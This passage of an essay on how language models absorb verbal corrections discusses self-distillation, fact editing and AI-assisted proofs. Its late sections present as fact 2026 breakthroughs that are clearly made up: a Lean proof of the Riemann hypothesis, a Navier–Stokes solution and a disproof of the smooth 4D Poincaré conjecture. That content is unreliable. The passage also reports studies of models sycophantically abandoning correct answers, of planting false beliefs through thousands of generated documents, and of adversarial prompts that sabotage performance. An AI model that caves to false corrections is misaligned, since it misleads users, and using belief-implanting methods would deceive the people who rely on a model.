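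The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Flash on mathematics dialogues with a teacher that could see the solution. When they tested it on three kinds of problem it hadn't practised, again with a teacher's help, its average score rose from 31.9 to 38.9 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers made no difference. Two thirds of the gain came from a test of language puzzles. So using corrections is at least partly a skill that a model can learn in one subject and apply in others.

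When Flash was also trained to predict the teacher's criticism, it could criticise its own attempts, and it did even better that way than with a teacher. A model that learns from being corrected about whales may therefore come closer to finding mistakes without help, as the five-year-old did with the biggest number.

### Why an old answer does harm

Models also have trouble when users only add details, without correcting them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he needs 60 snowballs and that some melt. Over more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, the average score was 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when the models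 received the whole instruction at once.

The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on their own wrong answer. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 per cent when the pieces arrived one by one, 76.6 when the user also repeated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when it saw the same list without the earlier conversation. The list contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation was still lowering its score. This is to be expected, because a wrong answer stays in the input along with its correction, and both can influence every later token.

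Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can solve these tasks but misjudge what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, give this some support. They trained small models to answer in a long conversation as the models would have answered a single complete message, and the models recovered 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. The researchers note that even frontier models still have the problem.

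A user may also need to teach a model much more than one fact. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 texts containing new or obscure information, such as the laws of an invented country, and set tasks that depended on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Without the texts, the success rate was below 1 per cent, so the models did learn something from them. Still, they often failed because they ignored what the text said. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up that used group chats and other everyday records, the best model solved 19.3 per cent. Texts in the original test averaged about 10,000 tokens, and graders checked each answer against about 17 criteria, so these scores probably understate how well a model can use a single sentence.

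### Giving in to false corrections

Models also abandon right answers when a user objects, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?", which contains no information about the problem, led models to change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers. Explicit false claims led them to change 15 to 34 per cent.

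The newest models are better at resisting wrong corrections. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested them on engineering problems about the forces in a structure, with a student who presented correct work and insisted that it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra upheld the work 96.5 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5 per cent. Some of the errors may come from problems the models couldn't solve. But even on problems that each model had already solved by itself, the proprietary models rejected the correct work 12.4 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 1.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 per cent for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

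A model that resists challenges might simply keep every answer, right or wrong, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts both how often a challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user challenges every answer. If the model gives up one in eight of its right answers, it loses ten, so it has to correct half of its 20 wrong answers to break even.

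Studies disagree about whether challenging a model's answer helps when the challenge contains no new information. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges lead models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether they do more good than harm depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. A model allowed to write enough to reason through the question can find its own mistake after such a challenge. Differences in length limits, models or questions might explain the disagreement.

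A model may accept a false correction for the same reason that it can accept a true one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models respond to any new claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. If so, training a model to use corrections more readily could make it easier to mislead, a danger that Klissarov and colleagues also mention. To avoid this, the model would have to judge whether the claim is true. "A whale is a mammal" fits with blowholes and milk, while "a whale is a plant" is easy to reject because it conflicts with nearly everything people know about whales. But to check a plausible claim about the forces in a bridge, the model may have to work through the problem again. So a machine that learns mainly from corrections in words may still need some explicit reasoning to decide which ones to accept.

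### Improving a system by rewriting its instructions

GEPA, a program by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, accepts a correction only if it improves results. It keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly rewrites a system's instructions:

1. It runs the system on a few tasks and records the reasoning, the scores and any comments, such as error messages.
2. A language model reads this record and revises the instructions.
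3. GEPA tries the new instructions on the same tasks and discards them unless the score rises.
4. It tests the surviving versions on more tasks and usually starts the next revision from one that is the best on at least one task.

In one experiment, the system had to search for documents twice to answer a question. GEPA's revised instructions told it to use the second search to look for what was still missing instead of repeating the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the system should search for the region.

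Across six sets of tasks, GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9 per cent and used about six times as many attempts. But reinforcement learning did better on the AIME, scoring 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. Perhaps people and models can't easily put the skills needed for competition mathematics into a page of advice.

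The instructions written for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. This is the advantage Smolensky saw in explicit rules, that one learner can pass them to another. The lessons worked on new questions of the same kind, so the system was doing more than memorising corrections to particular answers.

GEPA is less well protected against side effects. It measures only the tasks it has, so a revision could make the system worse at something else without anyone noticing. The researchers showed how fragile a prompt can be by running GEPA in reverse to look for harmful instructions. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model wrote a placeholder instead of its answer.

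Step 3 protects GEPA against many false lessons only because the tasks come with a way to score the answers. A user who says that a whale is a mammal usually provides no such scoring method, so the model has to evaluate the claim using the information it already has.

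## Can a correction in words change what a model has learned for good?

A user can correct a language model about whales on Monday, see it draw the right conclusions, and have to correct it again on Tuesday.

Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), called this a "huge huge problem" and compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. When a pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel thinks no child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

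When Patel wrote essays with a language model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good ones after he had rewritten some of them. By the next session, the improvement was gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortens long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

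The saxophone is a slightly unfair example, because people can't learn to play it from words alone either. They have to play, listen and adjust. This is a difficulty for the sufficiency view, which relies on words to correct pattern recognition's mistakes. Its defenders can reply that practice also teaches patterns, and that models practise during reinforcement learning. But once developers release a model, what it learns in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next.

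To answer Patel's objection, a method would have to make a correction last beyond the conversation, update whatever follows from it and leave everything else unchanged. It would have to do this hundreds of times in a row, since Patel's standard is a video editor after six months in the job. It would also have to work with the little feedback a busy employer gives. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to the essay that models fall short in degree, not in kind. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks they are improving at both.

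### Training on the sentence itself

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the correction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed how little a model can learn from this. The researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. The researchers then tested whether the model could give the description when asked about the name, and the name when asked about the description.

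| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that the fictional Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had also trained on other facts in both orders. GPT-4 seemed to have the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

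The likely reason is that training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, and nothing in that process makes A more likely after B. The model can still make the reverse inference easily when the statement is in its prompt, because attention can look up either half. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered almost perfectly with all the facts in the prompt but answered almost no questions correctly after fine-tuning.

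*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". "Whales are mammals" implies that mammals include whales, but not that all mammals are whales. When Lampinen and colleagues tested categories like these, fine-tuning alone did lead to some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the training text helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" but not "eagles are birds" might still call eagles birds because it has also learned that they have wings.

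Researchers have found several ways to avoid the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds training examples that map a name only to itself. These examples contain no information about the reversed facts, but they change how training adjusts the weights.

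These methods don't necessarily give a model one fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training in which the model fills in hidden words. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to between 45 and 86 per cent, depending on the type of model. Accuracy fell back to zero when they never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Inside the successful models, a fact and its reversal were no closer together than unrelated facts, or only as close as two facts about the same person. The models seem to have stored two separate facts, though the tests could have missed a more complicated link between them.

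Lampinen and colleagues propose a more general remedy. Because a model reasons better about text in its prompt than about text it was trained on, they had a model read the training documents and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as having all the facts in the prompt, and in some of their other tests it worked better. The method didn't solve their hardest problem, in which the model knew nothing about an animal except its category.

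Many corrections are instructions, such as "ask a question before you give advice". Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model could learn to follow an instruction by training on its text alone, without examples of it being followed. This didn't work by itself, but it did once the researchers also trained the model on other instructions paired with examples of their use, which taught it how instructions in its training data relate to behaviour. One short program in the training data could then replace up to 100 worked examples. The model still followed such instructions less reliably than instructions in its prompt, and it learned procedures better from code than from English.

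Training can teach a model at least as well as examples in its prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages. Fine-tuning did better on sentences like those in training and equally well on unfamiliar kinds. The main difficulty with a correction is that a single sentence states so little of what follows from it.

### Editing one stored fact

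Engineers can try to find the stored fact and change it instead of training the model. They write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris, and choose a new object, such as Rome. Editing methods such as AlphaEdit treat part of the network as a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for "France" is a key, and calculate a change to the weights that links this key to "Rome".

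A model with this edit should also say that the Tiber flows through the French capital. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the leading methods often failed to produce consequences like this, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models find questions that combine two facts especially hard, and that their performance falls further as the number of steps increases.

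An edit might also work through a shortcut, such as making the model say "Rome" whenever France comes up. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual tests miss this because they include too few cases where the new answer would be wrong. In one of the paper's tests, all nine leading methods failed completely on all four datasets.

Repeated editing gives worse results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that under realistic conditions, with up to 1,000 edits one after another, most methods gave the edited answer only 9.3 per cent of the time on average, though a form of fine-tuning managed 40.5 per cent. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), three of five combinations of model and method did no better than random guessing on the general-knowledge test MMLU after 1,000 edits. One of the three used an aggressive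 kind of fine-tuning. The standard measure of whether the edits had worked stayed at 100 per cent throughout, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed the damage.

### Thousands of documents about one fact

In ordinary training data, an important fact appears in many contexts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Believe It or Not* to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They gave a language model a detailed description of a world where this was true and had it write 40,000 documents set in that world, including textbook passages and news articles. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

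The researchers tested 24 false claims, and for most of them the training worked very well. The model used the new baking temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of how much a bakery should spend on equipment maintenance. It usually kept its new belief even when the researchers warned it that they had just trained it on something false, or when another model argued with it over four turns. Putting a false claim in the prompt affected about as wide a range of answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged in these ways. Direct editing did badly on almost every test.

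The variety of documents mattered more than their apparent authority. Training on paraphrases of the same description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when they asked about its consequences. Replacing real experts in the documents with invented ones made no difference.

These results show that ordinary training can change a belief and many of its consequences together. But each claim took about 20 million tokens of documents, and beliefs generally began to change after one to five million. By contrast, a child can learn from one sentence that a whale is not a fish. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, which is reasonable for an important fact but far too much for a minor correction, such as a podcaster's opinion of one paragraph.

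Claims that contradict basic science were harder to teach. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law in physics problems but could still spot the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As a side effect of training, models tended to mention the new claim when answering barely related questions, though adding web pages to the training data and starting each document with a special marker greatly reduced this.

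The method's success is also a danger, because the training includes no check on whether a claim is true. Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model several false beliefs and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, which made almost no difference to those beliefs. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F. A system that trained itself on what users told it would need to judge their claims before training, since it might be unable to correct a mistake by reasoning afterwards.

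### Training on written principles

Developers also want to correct how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) did this with a list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

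OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) taught models the text of the company's safety policies. OpenAI put the relevant policy in a model's prompt and had the model reason about how to answer each request. It then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Anthropic's longer constitution of 2026 explains the reasons for its rules, and the company has Claude use it to write training material, including documents about the constitution itself. This is similar to Slocum and colleagues' method, but they tested only factual claims, so their results do not show that documents can also instil values.

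Each case is an example of context distillation, in which a model produces a behaviour with some text in its prompt and is then trained to produce it without the text. Earlier versions mostly used a fixed text, such as a set of guidelines, so they suited general principles better than corrections to individual answers.

### Learning to do without the feedback

Self-distillation applies the same idea to individual corrections. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles:

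1. The student gets only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also has a good example answer, or a relevant text, in its prompt. It calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student might write.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This amounts to giving the student a reward for each token:

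*reward = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)*

Suppose the student is completing "A whale is a kind of". The student gives "fish" a probability of 80 per cent and "mammal" 10 per cent, while the teacher, which has the correction in its prompt, gives them 5 and 90 per cent. The reward is then about −2.8 for "fish" and 2.2 for "mammal", using natural logarithms. Where student and teacher already agree, the reward is zero, so the parts of the answer that were right stay much as they were.

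The researchers tried this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that were not in the model's original training data. They asked the model both direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions (fully correct) | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 9% | 7% |
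| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model access to the article. In another experiment, the researchers taught one model to use software tools, then to answer science questions, and then to answer medical ones. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped as soon as it began to learn another.

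The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, which was too poor at using the example in its prompt to be a good teacher. It did four percentage points better at seven billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion. Some students also copied their teacher's opening phrase, "Based on the text...", although they had no text.

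The teacher's extra text can also be criticism. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model answers, receives feedback and tries again, and is then trained to give the improved answer the first time. Other methods learn from program errors or human comments, according to the survey *A Brief Overview* (2026). In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that criticism of each step beat a reference solution by about five percentage points, and beat reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used by 16 points. A reference solution differs from the student's answer in wording and approach, so it pushes the student to change even the steps it got right.

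This comes much closer to a normal saxophone lesson, in which the same pupil plays, hears what went wrong and keeps the improvement. The main difference is that the model needs many more lessons, and someone else usually chooses the exercises.

### When the correction contradicts a habit

The disasters of 2025 were new to the model, whereas a correction contradicts something it has already learned. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs on two small models, including some on tasks that contradicted what the models had learned. In one task, the models had to do arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written 10. In another, the directions were secretly rotated, so that "down" meant left.

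On these tasks, the usual form of self-distillation worked less well. It corrects the student's own answers, but a student with a firm habit keeps giving the old kind of answer and seldom reaches the point where the new rule would matter. When the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers instead, it typically gained about eight more percentage points on the new task, with almost no extra forgetting.

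For the same amount of learning, both kinds of self-distillation usually caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But on most tasks, ordinary fine-tuning produced the most learning overall, while lowering scores on tests of general ability by 3 to 21 percentage points more. So Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that self-distillation consistently does better holds for the balance between learning and forgetting, but not for learning alone.

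The researchers also varied how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's. A teacher that never changes can't benefit from what the student has learned, while one that changes too fast copies the student's mistakes and teaches them back. At the fastest rate they tried, one of the models was no better at the new tasks than before training, and sometimes worse. The best rate depended on the task and the model, so an automatic system would have to find a safe setting for each new kind of correction.

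### Learning on the job in 2026

By late 2026, researchers were trying to let models change themselves during use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a model with 27 billion weights that works out which of them to change. The researchers call the separation between training and use "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". Downes (2026), in a commentary, thinks people may come to see the work as a major turning point. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. But repairing deliberate damage differs from absorbing six months of an employer's comments, because the damaged model had already worked.

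The simplest way to make a correction last is still to write it down outside the model's weights. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro saved lessons from the feedback on one task and could look them up during the next. After two rounds of feedback, they did as well as or better than models that criticised and rewrote every answer using the marking criteria. Each model was tested on only 15 tasks, in groups of three, so the experiment can't show what happens to such a memory after hundreds of lessons.

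These are the notes in Patel's saxophone story, and they work better for a model than for a child. A language model can follow a written rule straight away if the rule covers the case and the model finds it at the right moment. Notes are also easy to inspect and delete, and they don't damage unrelated abilities as 1,000 edits can. They work less well for things people can't easily put into words, such as what makes a clip funny. For those, some change to the weights seems more promising. A summary may also leave out a detail that later matters. None of these experiments followed a model through months of ordinary work.

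### Which methods are ad hoc?

The sufficiency view is more interesting if networks can take corrections without ad hoc machinery. Otherwise its defenders could add a new device for every failure and still call the result pattern recognition. A reasonable test is whether the same method works for corrections on different subjects and in different forms. Training passes this test, since the same procedure teaches a network about whales and table manners.

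| Method | How it changes the weights | What it needs besides the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the sentence | Ordinary text prediction | Nothing |
| Direct editing | A calculation aimed at one fact | The fact as subject, relation and object |
| Generated documents | Ordinary text prediction | A model to write thousands of documents |
| Self-distillation | Matching a copy's predictions | A copy with the correction in its prompt |
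| Saved notes | It doesn't | Storage and a way to find the right note |

Direct editing is ad hoc by this standard. It can represent "the capital of France is Rome" but has no obvious way to represent "be less formal with my regular customers". Slocum and colleagues had trouble fitting even the result of a referendum into the required form. Training on reversed text is a borderline case because it works for any subject but helps with only one kind of inference.

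Generated documents, self-distillation and saved notes all pass the test because the extra equipment each needs doesn't depend on what the correction is about. Training from written principles passes for the same reason, at least when a model writes the examples and judges the answers.

A stricter reading of "without ad hoc machinery" would require ordinary training on the correction alone to be enough. The models in these experiments don't meet that standard, as the reversal curse and the 9 per cent score on the disaster articles show. But people don't meet it either. Someone with severe damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories, can understand a correction but forget it a few minutes later. People seem to need special machinery to make a correction last, and that machinery isn't a set of logical rules.

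The methods that carry a correction through to its consequences depend on something that looks like reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues' model wrote out inferences before training, and a self-distillation teacher has to work out what the correction implies for each new question. Training then stores the results. This fits the learned reasoning view better than the idea that a sentence can adjust a pattern directly, but nobody gave these models rules of inference for the purpose.

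## Have the hardest results needed built-in logic?

In 2024, AI systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, using formal logic in every step of their proofs. In 2025, models from two companies reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that proof was 17 million lines of formal logic. Formal logic had different roles in these cases, and not all of them support the view that designers have to build it in.

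### Four jobs for logic

Formal logic can do four things for an AI system:

- It can do the reasoning itself, as in Cyc, where an inference engine draws the conclusions.
- It can be a tool that a model calls when it chooses, as when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and ran programs to work out hidden circuits.
- It can supply the reward in training, by showing which of a model's attempted proofs are valid.
- It can check a finished result.

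These jobs differ in what would happen without the logic. Cyc couldn't conclude anything without its engine. A model that lost its tool could still reason, but would do worse on some problems. A model that learned from a logical reward no longer needs that reward after training. Without a final check, the result would be the same, but people would have less reason to trust it.

Only cases of the first kind clearly support the design claim, that AGI needs logical machinery built in by its designers. Whether tools support it is disputed. The other two jobs could matter a great deal to the people developing or using a system without being part of its own reasoning.

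### How a program searches for a proof

DeepMind entered two systems in 2024. One of them, AlphaGeometry 2, had a logical engine that started from the facts about a diagram and applied the rules of geometry until it could derive nothing new. If it hadn't reached the desired conclusion, a language model suggested adding something to the diagram, and the engine tried again.

Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might suggest marking D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. Although the language model suggested the midpoint, the engine did the deduction, so built-in logic did the reasoning here.

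The other system, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. An unfinished proof in Lean has a list of goals, which are statements still to be proved. A command called a tactic either finishes a goal or replaces it with others that are hopefully easier. Suppose the goal is to show that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The search works like this:

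1. The network reads the goal and proposes several tactics, with a probability for each. One of them might be induction.
2. Lean carries out each tactic the program tries. If a tactic is illegal, Lean returns an error and that branch ends. Induction is legal, and it replaces the goal with two new ones: that the claim is true for *n* = 0, and that if it is true for some *n*, it is also true for *n* + 1.
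3. The network estimates how promising the new goals look.
4. The program uses these estimates to choose which branch to explore next, and repeats the process until some branch has no goals left.

Induction succeeds only if the program proves both new goals. The first is trivial, and the second is easy algebra, because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². When the program can try several tactics on the same goal, only one has to work.

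In step 4, the program has to explore promising branches without neglecting the rest. AlphaProof adapted its search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which picks the option with the highest value of

*Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)*

where *Q* is how well the option has turned out so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the program has searched from this position, *n* is how many of those times it chose this option, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that in 100 searches the program has chosen induction 80 times, with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.6, and has chosen another tactic ten times, with *Q* = 0.4 and *P* = 0.3. If *c* is 1, induction scores 0.57 and the other tactic 0.67, so the program tries the other tactic next, although it has done worse so far.

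Lean also supplied the training reward. DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to propose those steps again. Training continued during the contest, on variations of the problems AlphaProof was trying to solve.

AlphaProof is harder to classify than AlphaGeometry 2. Its network chose the steps, but Lean computed what followed from each one, and some of Lean's tactics can do many steps of algebra on their own. So Lean did part of the reasoning, as well as supplying the reward and checking the result.

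### From Lean to ordinary language

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems then ran for two to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model, had scored 35. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or mathematical software, and that only 26 of the 630 contestants beat it. The IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest that used Lean. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes,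 said the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

By 2026 this ability was cheap. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave that year's problems to eight models and had the proofs graded blind. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold. Its run cost about 1/140 as much as a run with Claude Fable 5.

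These results are strong evidence against the design claim, at least for this kind of mathematics. The 2025 models did better than the 2024 systems in much less time, without a logical engine, and they also solved that year's geometry problem. Neither company has fully published its training methods, so formal proofs may have supplied some of the reward during training, though the finished models could work without them.

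Formal systems also kept improving. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, translates problems into Lean itself before proving them, so experts don't have to. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, eight of them within the exam time. The first problem alone took 110 minutes, seven million tokens and 652 lines of Lean, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. But Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to grade it, which matters more in research, where a proof may be too long for anyone to read.

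### The discoveries of 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to a report in The Decoder that month. Williams (2026) calls it the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

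The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, found by July, needed even less checking. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials can undo the map. Researchers found a counterexample in three dimensions with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Checking such a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

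Lean became much more important in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, published three results that Lean had verified but held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

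In November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the hypothesis is that every input where it equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

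Alpöge published the proof only in Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Within a day of the announcement, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

At this length, formal checking is necessary. Suppose a very careful author averages one mistake per million lines. The chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake is about *e*^(−17), or one in 24 million. Lean flags each invalid step, so the author can fix mistakes one at a time. Models that write long proofs in Lean typically split them into small lemmas and revise each one until Lean accepts it. If Claude worked this way, it used Lean during the writing as well as for the final check.

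Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) raises another possibility, that the theorem in Lean might not be the one mathematicians mean. Lean can check that a statement follows from certain definitions, but people have to check that the definitions are right. They had some help in this case, because mathematicians had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports. The organisations behind Lean and its library endorsed Alpöge's proof as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

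The Riemann proof doesn't show that a human-level system needs a proof assistant. No person could write or check 17 million lines by hand, so a human-level system doesn't have to either. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, according to Williams, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is right, a person found a proof using only ordinary language and notation.

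In December, OpenAI published six papers, written by an internal model, that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches up their points. They are also smoothly equivalent if some such map and its inverse have derivatives everywhere. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. One exception is enough to disprove this, but the proof has to rule out every possible smooth equivalence between that space and the sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces.

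The model found two such arguments, and Lean has checked only one of them. The main paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. The Lean proof uses a different method, which counts solutions to equations from physics called monopole equations. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one exception, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. The mathematician and Lean developer Kim Morrison helped develop the approach in the main paper. That approach has no Lean proof, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that it may be "nonsense" and invites readers to have their own AIs write one.

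The same model produced both arguments, so it evidently didn't need Lean to come up with this kind of mathematics. Checking one of the arguments in Lean made it certain, while specialists have to read the other to judge whether it is correct.

| Result | Logic in finding the answer | How people know it is right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | The engine did the deduction | The engine's rules |
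| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean carried out each step and supplied the reward | Lean |
| IMO gold scores, 2025 | None in use; training unpublished | Human graders |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | None known | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian, July 2026 | None known | A short calculation |
| Riemann, November 2026 | Lean probably guided the writing | Several proof checkers |
| Smooth Poincaré, December 2026 | Not disclosed | Lean, for one exception |

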